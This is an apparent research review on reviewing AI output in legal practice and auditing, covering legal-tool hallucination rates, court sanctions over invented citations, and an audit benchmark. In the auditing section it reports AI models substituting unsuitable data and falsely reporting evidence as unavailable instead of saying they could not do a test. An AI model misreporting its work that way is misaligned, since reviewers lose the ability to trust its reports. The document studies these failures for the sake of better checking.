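Part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. A memo that gets an unusually high grade has often had some luck with the grader, so it would tend to get a lower grade the second time even if nobody changed it, and a memo with an unusually low grade would tend to get a higher one. The study had no group that revised without AI, so it's hard to tell how much of the change Gemini caused.

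Lawyers who use AI to polish their own work can have their word processor mark every change and then accept or reject each one. A change from "must" to "should" is much harder to miss this way than in a clean copy.

### How often research tools are wrong

The number of errors a reviewer has to find depends on the tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three commercial research products and checked the answers by hand. The products were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, all launched between October 2023 and January 2024. Some questions were about general legal rules, and others were about law that had changed or varied between courts. Another 22 contained a false premise, to test whether the tool would correct it.

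Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. By this definition, the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers correct and properly supported, compared with 42% for Westlaw's product. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

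LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. In one answer about abortion law, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that no court had overturned, but relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed and was still valid would have missed the error.

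Even at the lower error rate of 17%, a lawyer who builds a brief from ten answers would have an 84% chance of including at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.83^10). The table shows how many wrong answers would remain in such a brief on average.

| Share of answers that are wrong | No check | Reviewer catches half | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 17% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
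| 2% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Unchecked output from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time would contain fewer errors than output from the 17% tool after a review that caught half of its errors. But people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors from a poor tool may catch fewer than half from a good one.

The products have changed since these tests, and newer figures are scarce. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still cites the 17% to 33% range for commercial tools. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders asked Google's NotebookLM 100 questions, which it could answer using a small set of relevant briefs. The defenders found problems in 66% of the answers, but that figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because they also counted answers that missed the legal context.

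In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three general AI systems in early 2026 on 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all 20 problems about forming a contract right, but only 7 of the 10 about a part of the law that India's parliament had amended in 2018. Perplexity got 6 of those 10 right, and Meta AI got 5.

The systems also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 on 6.7% of all the problems, Perplexity on 15% and Meta AI on 31.7%. The systems may have sounded surer than usual because the instructions told them to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict. Still, a lawyer who checked only the answers that sounded doubtful would have missed these errors. It would be more sensible to check most carefully in areas where the law has recently changed.

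### What lawyers find hard to check

Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and an investigator. Several worried more about misleading summaries than about obvious citation errors. One said legal research tools often cite real cases for points the cases don't support. For example, a tool might report that Missouri courts are split on whether to recognize temporary insanity as a defense, and cite a case as accepting it under certain conditions. The lawyer then reads the case and finds nothing of the kind in it.

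Another asked about ordering a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. The tool suggested a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial and didn't address that question.

All 17 people said that a human has to verify what AI produces, but 59% had never used AI professionally, so many were describing what they would do. Public defenders are also short of time. Cheong and colleagues cite caseloads of up to 1,000 clients in Louisiana, which leave a few hours for each client. One participant wanted a rule requiring human checks, because people under time pressure would be tempted to accept AI output unchecked.

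In a survey of business lawyers reported in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025), 35% said easier verification would do the most to increase their use of AI, while 21% chose better accuracy.

Software can speed up checking by showing where an AI draft came from. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints. When the software highlighted the words in the complaint that had most influenced the summary, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148. Highlighting words that appeared in both texts saved no time.

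Nielsen and colleagues then tested highlighting on 206 law students, who had to find particular passages in a complaint and judge its quality. Students with highlighting worked about 30% faster and did no worse on any measure of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference.

With highlighting, the two employees worked faster and trusted the summaries more, but this doesn't show that they got better at finding errors. These changes are an improvement only if they still caught as many mistakes. Highlighting also draws attention to the passages the AI system used. If a summary leaves out one of the plaintiff's claims, that claim is probably in a passage without highlighting.

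### Trusting the draft too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It seems to affect some lawyers, since a tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. But the tracker can't show how common the problem is, because nobody counts the hallucinations that lawyers remove before filing.

Warnings don't seem to be enough to stop people from submitting AI errors. Alimardani's *Borderline disaster* (2025) reports on law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia who used AI for an assignment. Their teachers explained why they had to verify the output and gave them feedback on their use of the tools, but a notable portion still handed in fabricated or inaccurate material. LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* reports that the research found "verification drift", in which people start out cautious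 and gradually come to trust the polished answers.

Experience with AI errors may prompt more checking than warnings do. John and colleagues surveyed 380 law students in India about how often they checked AI citations by hand. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. John and colleagues suggest that students start checking after AI has misled them.

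The opposite explanation is just as plausible, because students who check more citations will find more fake ones, and those who never check may have received fakes without knowing it. The students also reported their own habits and were not a random sample. A law school could test the first explanation by giving half a class an exercise with hidden fabricated citations, then comparing how carefully both halves check their next assignment.

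Legal professionals don't always defer to software. In 2002, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent offenders, hoping to keep a quarter of those offenders out of prison. According to research that Nielsen and colleagues review, the judges followed the scores selectively, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. A judge who receives a score still has to decide on a sentence, but a lawyer can accept a finished draft by doing nothing, which may be why drafts are riskier.

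### Testing practicing lawyers

No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors practicing lawyers catch in AI drafts. Schwarcz said in May 2026 that even repeating the student trials with experienced lawyers would take about 100 participants, and that the money to pay each of them for three hours was hard to find. At $300 an hour, their time would cost $90,000, which a large law firm or legal publisher could afford.

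Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to benefit more from AI than students do, because senior lawyers spend much of their careers judging other people's drafts. Older research on checking is mixed on this. Professionals corrected more spreadsheet errors than students did, but senior auditors were worse than junior ones at spotting wrong figures. Senior lawyers might notice weak arguments but miss altered quotations.

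An experiment to settle the question could work like this:

1. Researchers have a current AI system write four short briefs, and experts correct any errors they find. The researchers then plant four errors in each of two briefs: an invented case, an altered quotation, a real case cited for a point it doesn't make, and the removal of a controlling case. The other two briefs stay clean.
2. Each lawyer gets the briefs, the case files and a normal legal database, with instructions to prepare the briefs for filing. The researchers don't mention planted errors until afterwards.
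3. They tell a random half of the lawyers that an AI system wrote the drafts and the other half that a junior lawyer did.
4. They record which errors each lawyer fixes, how many correct passages the lawyer wrongly changes, and how long the work takes.

With 100 lawyers and eight errors each, there would be 800 chances to find an error. A careful lawyer will tend to find more errors of every kind, so these chances are not independent and the earlier formula for batches applies. With *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 800 ÷ 2.4, or about 333. If the lawyers found half of the errors, the margin of uncertainty would be about 5 percentage points either way.

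Comparing the two halves would be less precise. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it could miss a modest automation bias. Detecting a 5-point difference would require about 900 lawyers.

The separate results for each kind of error would probably be the most useful. If lawyers caught nearly every invented case but only a quarter of the relevant cases the draft left out, a firm would know to spend its time on further research instead of rechecking the citations. The researchers would need realistic errors, ideally ones that current tools have made, and new ones as the tools changed.

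## Court cases over invented citations: which check failed

Nobody has measured how often practicing lawyers catch errors in AI drafts, so court orders are the best evidence of how lawyers miss them. A *hallucinated citation* is an AI system's reference to a source that does not exist or does not match. Judges who learn of one in a filing often make the lawyers explain who wrote, read and signed the filing. Their answers show where each check failed, but only for errors that somebody noticed.

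### Trusting a colleague

In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed it. Judge Castel found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that LoDuca had read the brief for flow and grammar but had not opened any of the cases it cited or asked Schwartz about the research.

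Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of the missing ones. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case.

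Castel then ordered the lawyers to produce the cases, and LoDuca signed an affidavit attaching fake excerpts. The *Varghese* excerpt begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, they also had to write to each judge named as an author of a fake opinion.

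In the audit experiments, reviewers who knew the preparer did better on complex work. LoDuca knew Schwartz well but used that as a reason not to check. He could also infer little about this brief from their 25 years together, because Schwartz had always practiced in state courts and was using a new tool on an unfamiliar area of law.

### Passing work between firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), two law firms represented the same client. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, where lawyers copied it into the brief. According to an order by Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of the case (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations. The K&L Gates lawyers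 did not know that the outline came from AI, and they did not ask.

Even a spot check would probably have revealed the problem. Nine of the 27 citations were wrong, so a random sample of five would have had an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

Wilner admitted that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked up the cases. He threw out the client's briefs on the issue, refused the request they supported, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, calling the episode a "collective debacle".

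England's High Court considered two similar cases together in June 2025. In one, *Ayinde v Haringey*, a barrister drafted a homeless man's claim against a council and cited five cases that did not exist. The law centre that had instructed her relied on her work. When the council's lawyers couldn't find the cases, the law centre dismissed the problem as cosmetic. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or cited fake cases deliberately. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and the High Court referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

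In the other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the client did the legal research with AI and his solicitor relied on it. Eighteen of the 45 cases they cited did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator too. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) counts 76 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by September 2026.

### Several signatures on one brief

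Four or five lawyers may be responsible for the same brief, and courts have divided the blame among them in different ways. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), lawyers at the firm Butler Snow were defending Alabama's former prison commissioner. One lawyer drafted two motions, and a partner added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The first lawyer filed the motions without checking the additions. The head of their group, whose name was also on the motions, left the checking to the other two. The opposing lawyers discovered that the added cases did not exist.

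Judge Anna Manasco penalized all three lawyers but cleared the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and responded quickly. She also cleared two other lawyers on the team. She thought a fine would be too weak, so she removed the three from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. They also had to show her order to their other clients and to the judges and opposing lawyers in their other cases.

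Many disputes involve *local counsel*, a lawyer licensed in the state who sponsors an out-of-state colleague and often signs the filings. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited nonexistent cases. FindLaw reports that all four lawyers had signed the filings. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides + "Rubberstamp[ing]" by "Local Counsel"* explains that the out-of-state lawyers wrote the briefs.

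In Kansas, five lawyers signed a brief. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the partners of the lawyer who wrote the brief never read it, an associate made a few changes but had not been told to check the citations, and local counsel looked it over quickly. The US District Court for the District of Kansas held that all five had broken Rule 11 by signing.

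In Pennsylvania, a new lawyer prepared a memorandum, and the senior lawyer did not read the cases it cited. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the senior lawyer then asked local co-counsel to sign and file the memorandum, and later fired the new lawyer.

The table shows how courts treated the people who had relied on someone else's draft.

| Case | Who relied on the draft | What the court did to them |
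|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | The lawyer who filed it and the head of the group | Same penalties as the partner who used ChatGPT |
| *Withers* | Local counsel on both sides | Removed from the case, as were the authors |
| Kansas | Four co-signers | Found that all had broken Rule 11, but released one from further sanctions |
| Pennsylvania | Senior lawyer and local co-counsel | One paid $4,000 to a legal charity, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy |
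| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | Local counsel | Ordered to pay $14,205.66, 15% of the other side's fees |
| Delaware, November 2026 | Local counsel | Found a breach of conduct rules but imposed no fine |

The penalty details for *Withers* come from Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time*, those for Pennsylvania from Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026), and those for *Couvrette* from The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026).

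The Delaware ruling is the most lenient toward local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two other lawyers but none on local counsel. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. It seems fair to go easier on someone who had little time and was honest about it. But if a late draft becomes an accepted excuse, lawyers will have less reason to insist on getting drafts early. Local counsel could avoid the problem by agreeing on a deadline with the out-of-state firm and asking the court for more time if the firm misses it.

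### Safeguards that failed

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known firms, had both an AI policy and a separate process for reviewing citations. In April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted errors in the motion, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, wrote to the judge that the lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that the citation review had missed the errors.

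Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that Dietderich listed the fabricated or incorrect citations, misquotations and other mistakes in a schedule. The firm also rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more errors that it attributed to AI.

A *cite-check* means looking up each source to confirm that it exists, is quoted correctly and supports the point. A full cite-check would almost certainly catch a case that does not exist, so the second review probably skipped some citations or checked only their format. A firm can prevent this by having the reviewer save a copy of each case, or a link to it, next to the citation. A missing copy or link would then show that nobody had finished the check.

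In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California lawyer drafted a brief, had ChatGPT improve it and ran the result through other AI tools to look for errors. He did not read the final version before filing it. Of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief, 21 were false, so looking up any three would have exposed the problem.

The court fined him $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fake quotations either. The judges found them. Reading the cases an opponent cites is an old and useful check, but a lawyer who files a brief can't count on anyone doing it.

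The output of AI tools made for lawyers still needs checking. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. Vaquill, which sells legal data, quotes the appeals court's warning that errors remain possible "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

Lawyers can also misunderstand what a tool does. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for State Farm who wrongly thought an AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw account and checked its own citations. Nonexistent cases ended up in eight filings. She could have tested the platform in a few minutes by entering a made-up citation and seeing whether it was flagged.

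### Correcting the first error but not the rest

One invented citation is strong evidence that there are more, but lawyers often fix only the one someone points out. In *Lacey*, Wilner emailed the lawyers about two citations he couldn't confirm. The same day, K&L Gates sent back a new version that left out those two but contained about six other AI errors. In the accompanying email, the firm thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI.

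*NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports on a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who, after learning that his quotations did not exist, removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI committee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The judge fined him $2,500.

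In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up. When a citation turns out to be fake, the lawyer has to find real authority for the point or drop the point.

Some lawyers deny the problem. The Delaware Court of Chancery recounts that in *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyers insisted the authorities they had cited were real and accused the other side of using the errors to gain an advantage.

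Courts have suggested that honesty might have reduced the penalty. Castel wrote that the *Mata* record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem after the airline's reply. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. According to Vaquill, the court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected their brief.

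A lawyer can also report the error before anyone else does. Choe-Groves, a judge hearing a patent case in Delaware, describes a lawyer who told the court in 2026 that his use of AI had put errors into a brief the two sides filed jointly. The lawyer still had to explain why the court should not penalize him.

### Mistakes in judges' own orders

Judges also sign drafts that other people wrote. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings that contained serious errors. They explained what happened in letters that the US Senate Judiciary Committee released in October.

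Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued a ruling in a shareholder lawsuit that misquoted cases and misstated the outcomes of some. A lawyer in the case pointed out the errors. Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had released the draft before his office finished its usual review.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programs in schools. The order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft it, and again the draft went out before the normal checks. Wingate said his office would add a second independent review and attach printed copies of the cited cases to final drafts.

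In both offices, someone released the draft before the review was complete. Better reviewers would not have prevented this, because the process allowed a draft to go out before they had finished. A bank's payment software won't release a wire until a second person approves it, and a court's filing system could hold an order the same way.

A Georgia trial judge signed a divorce order that the husband's lawyer had drafted, which is a common practice. The order relied on two cases that did not exist, which the judge could have discovered by looking them up. Instead, the wife had to appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

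### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reported that the database grew from 149 to 690 cases between June and December 2025. By November 23, 2026, it contained 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

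Vaquill analyzed the US cases in October 2026, when the total was 2,184.

| US cases in the database | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 (59%) |
| Lawyers | 587 (39%) |
| Lawyers: 2023 / 2024 / 2025 / 2026 to October 12 | 4 / 14 / 207 / 361 |
| Lawyers who received a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers with a financial penalty | 158 |
| Median financial penalty | $3,000 |
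| Largest financial penalty | $110,204.38 |

The largest penalty, in *Couvrette*, includes the other side's legal fees. A Chicago lawyer and his firm had to pay a total of $59,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150, which one expert called the country's highest figure, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

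Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, reviewed 114 US cases over invented citations involving lawyers in 2025 and found that about 90% of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. This doesn't prove that small firms are more careless, because many American lawyers work in them. Lawyers in small practices may also have fewer colleagues to check their work and less access to expensive databases.

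The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise, though, as older decisions are added. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were apparently decisions from before October.

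Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. This is plausible, since Gubailovsky reports in the Russian magazine TechInsider that Stanford researchers found the newest models almost never invent references. But the fall could also mean that lawyers are checking more, or that judges no longer write about every fake citation.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so these figures don't give an error rate. If the number of such filings tripled while the number of cases doubled, the rate would have fallen by a third. Charlotin thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered.

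Charlotin's database also includes only decisions that address AI use in more than a passing reference, usually where the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) adds that many hallucinations never make it into a decision, and that most state trial court decisions don't appear on Westlaw. Lawyers may settle a case or replace a brief before a judge notices the error.

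Charlotin's database is especially likely to omit subtle errors. In a January 2026 copy, 47 of the 50 most recent decisions involved at least one invented source, and the other three involved false quotations. None concerned only misdescriptions of real cases, although public defenders say research tools often make that mistake. Even a judge who reads the cited case may take the misdescription for a lawyer's ordinary overstatement.

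Researchers have better figures for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated.

A similar study of court filings could start with 1,000 recent briefs, drawn at random, in which researchers look up every citation. If they found an invented case in five of the briefs, the estimated rate would be 0.5% of briefs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. At 30 citations per brief and two minutes per citation, this would take 1,000 hours, but courts would learn much more from it than from the number of sanctions. The researchers would also have to read a sample of the real cases, or they would miss the subtle errors too.

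### Why fines have not stopped it

The usual fine is small compared with the cost of checking every brief. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and it takes an hour to confirm that the 30 cases in a brief exist. Suppose also that the tool invents a case in one brief out of 50, and that courts catch every one and impose the median penalty of $3,000. Skipping the check then costs an average of $60 per brief in fines, while checking costs $300. The penalty would have to exceed $15,000 before the fine alone made checking worthwhile.

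As the tools improve, fines become an even weaker reason to check. If a tool invents a case in only one brief out of 500, the penalty would have to exceed $150,000 to justify checking on its own, more than any US lawyer in Vaquill's figures has paid. Lawyers also check to keep their clients and their licenses, and Manasco's penalties in *Johnson v. Dunn* made use of those reasons. A public order that a lawyer must show to every client probably hurts far more than a $3,000 fine.

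Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after large penalties. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a ruling against a lawyer of nearly 40 years' experience who could not explain why he hadn't verified his citations. He had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions and asked the judge to limit the new one to $950. In a libel case against MyPillow founder Mike Lindell, lawyers had to pay $6,000 in 2025 over AI errors. The next year the judge again found problems with citations and said that her earlier sanctions "have had little, if any, remedial impact" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Possible $5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell*, 2026).

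A penalty can only deter people who know they are taking a risk. Schwartz didn't know that ChatGPT invented cases, and the K&L Gates lawyers didn't know they were using AI output. People who represent themselves, the largest group in the US data, may never have heard of the earlier cases and have no law license to lose.

Wilner hoped that lawyers would be more careful if their clients could lose a case over fake citations. But he acknowledged that this punishes clients who did nothing wrong. Clients also don't always lose. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who filed fake citations still win because they were right about the law (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

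Courts could instead require a check before filing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida rule requiring each filing to include a statement that the authorities it cites exist and are accurately cited. Lawyers can sign such a statement without checking, just as they can sign a brief, so requiring a link to each case might work better. The lawyer would have to find the case to supply the link, and the judge's staff could open the link in seconds.

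### The cheapest check in each case

Preventing most of these failures would have taken minutes. The table gives the quickest check that would probably have exposed each problem, though a full cite-check takes longer.

| Failure | What people relied on | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | A trusted colleague | LoDuca looks up each case before signing |
| *Lacey* | Another firm's outline | K&L Gates asks how the other firm did the research, then looks up five citations |
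| *Ayinde* | A barrister's draft | The law centre looks up the five cases when the council questions them |
| *Al-Haroun* | A client's research | The solicitor looks up each case |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | A partner's late additions | The lawyer who files the motion looks up everything added since the draft |
| *Noland* | AI tools checking AI output | The lawyer looks up any three quotations |
| *Farris* | An AI tool made for lawyers | The lawyer opens each case in the legal database |
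| Sullivan & Cromwell | A second review | The reviewer attaches a copy of each case |
| Delaware, 2026 | A brief that arrived at the last minute | Local counsel searches for the case names and won't sign until they turn up |
| Partial corrections | Removing only the errors that someone pointed out | A lawyer rechecks every citation after the first fake |
| Neals and Wingate | A review that had not finished | The filing system holds the order until the reviewer approves it |
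| *Shahid v. Esaam* | A draft order from one side | The judge's staff looks up the cases before the judge signs |

The timing of the check matters as much as who does it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* and *Noland*, AI added the false material to a draft a lawyer had already written, so a check of that first draft would have missed it. Someone has to check the document after the last person or AI tool has changed it.

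## Checking AI work in auditing, accounting and banking

Looking up the invented cases in court filings would have shown that they didn't exist. An audit workpaper can be harder to check, because it may contain only real invoices and correct sums and still not support its conclusion. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI systems make such mistakes.

### How often AI workpapers passed

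Huang and colleagues created files for six fictional companies, with an average of 179 documents each, including ledgers, invoices and bank confirmations. They gave eleven AI models 45 tasks of the kind that junior auditors do, such as testing whether customers owe the amounts in the books. Each model did every task eight times. Each workpaper was graded on about ten points against reference answers that licensed auditors had prepared or reviewed, and it passed only if it got every point right.

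Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting 96% of the points right, but only 69% of its workpapers passed. Small error rates add up, so a model with an independent 96% chance of getting each of ten points right gets all ten right only about two times in three. If reviewers catch half of the faulty workpapers, about 15 of every 100 workpapers will still be faulty after review.

GPT-6 Astra's pass rate also rose with reasoning effort, from 44% at medium to 71% at maximum, which took about three times as long.

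| Workpaper | Passed, average of all models | Auditors' estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the ledger entries | 95% | 2–4 hours |
| Debts to suppliers | 68% | 4–6 hours |
| Cash | 56% | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 2–4 hours |
| Loans | 52% | 3–5 hours |
| Risky ledger entries | 17% | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 8% | 8–12 hours |
| Debts from customers | 4% | 6–10 hours |

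The models did worst on the three tasks that take auditors longest, so those workpapers need the closest review. The results don't show whether a junior auditor would have done better, because Huang and colleagues did not have enough workpapers prepared by people to measure human accuracy.

Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 tasks on all eight attempts, 19 on some attempts and 6 on none. If its failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, it would have passed only about two tasks all eight times. A firm could expose some of the failures on the 19 inconsistent tasks by running each task twice and comparing the answers. But on the 6 tasks the model never passed, it may make the same mistake every time, so two matching answers could both be wrong.

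### Four faults and how to notice them

Auditors compared some of the AI workpapers with ones that auditors had completed, and found four recurring faults.

Some models changed one part of a workpaper without accounting for the effect on the rest. In one table, for example, a model added figures that did not belong in the column's total. Adding up the column again won't reveal the error, because the arithmetic is correct. The reviewer has to compare the total with the ledger or check whether each row belongs in the total.

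Models also gave up too early when looking for evidence. One read a schedule of shipments around the end of the year, found that it lacked the necessary details and concluded that they weren't available, although they were in the full shipping log. A reviewer who sees "not available" should look through the list of files, and needs to know that companies usually keep such a log.

Other models relied on weak evidence. To check the amounts customers owed, they used a report of cash receipts that the client had prepared, when they should have used a bank statement. A client who invented a sale could also have invented the payment, so the reviewer has to look at who produced each document, even if the figures match.

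Finally, models used unsuitable data when the records they needed were missing. Auditors have to check for important events after the end of the financial year, but the files for one such test contained no records from that period. Models tested transactions from the year itself instead of reporting that they couldn't do the test. A reviewer could notice this by comparing the transaction dates with the period the test was meant to cover.

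A reviewer who only traced each figure back to the document the model cited would miss most of these faults. The reviewer has to start with the test's purpose and the evidence it needed. In the older workpaper experiments, seniors were better than staff auditors at spotting such conceptual errors, so a firm should be wary of leaving this review to its most junior people.

The way models write makes their work harder to review. Huang and colleagues found that models described at length how they had reached an answer, but were less clear about what the evidence showed and tended to write in sentence fragments. The typical model took 7 to 12 minutes on a task that would take an auditor 2 to 12 hours, but that comparison leaves out the time for senior review and corrections.

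Huang and colleagues also asked ten models to correct finished AI workpapers. Before correction, 13 of the 45 would have passed. This rose to 28 after Opus 5.5 corrected them, but only to 15 after GPT-6 Astra did. Every model improved the average score but made some workpapers worse. Workpapers that Opus 5.5 wrote from scratch passed slightly more often (69%) than those it corrected (62%). The difference could be due to chance, but an existing draft may mislead an AI reviewer as it can a human one.

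### Trusting AI too much

Accounting software can suggest a category for each transaction, such as travel or office supplies, along with a confidence score. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) studied how accountants use these suggestions, with data from 79 small and midsize firms and a survey of 277 accountants. Accountants still tended to follow the software when it suggested differing categories for an uncertain transaction, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

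Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software marked them as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions.

Accountants who ignore the software's confidence scores can miss an efficient way to find errors. Suppose the software categorizes 1,000 transactions and marks 100 of them as uncertain. Of those 100, 30 are wrong, compared with 18 of the other 900. An accountant who carefully checks the 100 uncertain ones can fix 30 of the 48 errors. Checking 100 at random would find only about 5 errors. This works only if the scores are reliable, which a firm can test by also checking a sample of the confident suggestions.

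Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, according to figures quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). They also used 12% more categories in their records, which Choi and Xie count as better reporting. But more detailed records can still be wrong, and these accountants weren't a random group, so AI may not have caused all of the difference. Better evidence on accuracy comes from a small pilot experiment, in which people randomly assigned to use AI categorized transactions faster and more accurately.

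In the preliminary study *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used planted errors to test how managers in finance and human resources reviewed five documents. The finance managers reviewed budgets. Some managers were told that an AI tool had produced the documents, some that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

On average, the description made no clear difference. But it did for the 23% of managers surveyed whose companies list AI agents on their organizational charts. Calling the preparer an AI employee instead of an AI tool lowered their detection rate from about 44% to 37%. These managers also asked for an additional review more often and took less responsibility for the result.

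This resembles how people check less when they know a partner is also checking. Because there was no clear effect overall, the difference in this subgroup could easily be due to chance, and another study would need to confirm it. Even without the label, managers in this group missed more than half of the errors, much like reviewers of human workpapers.

### Trusting AI too little

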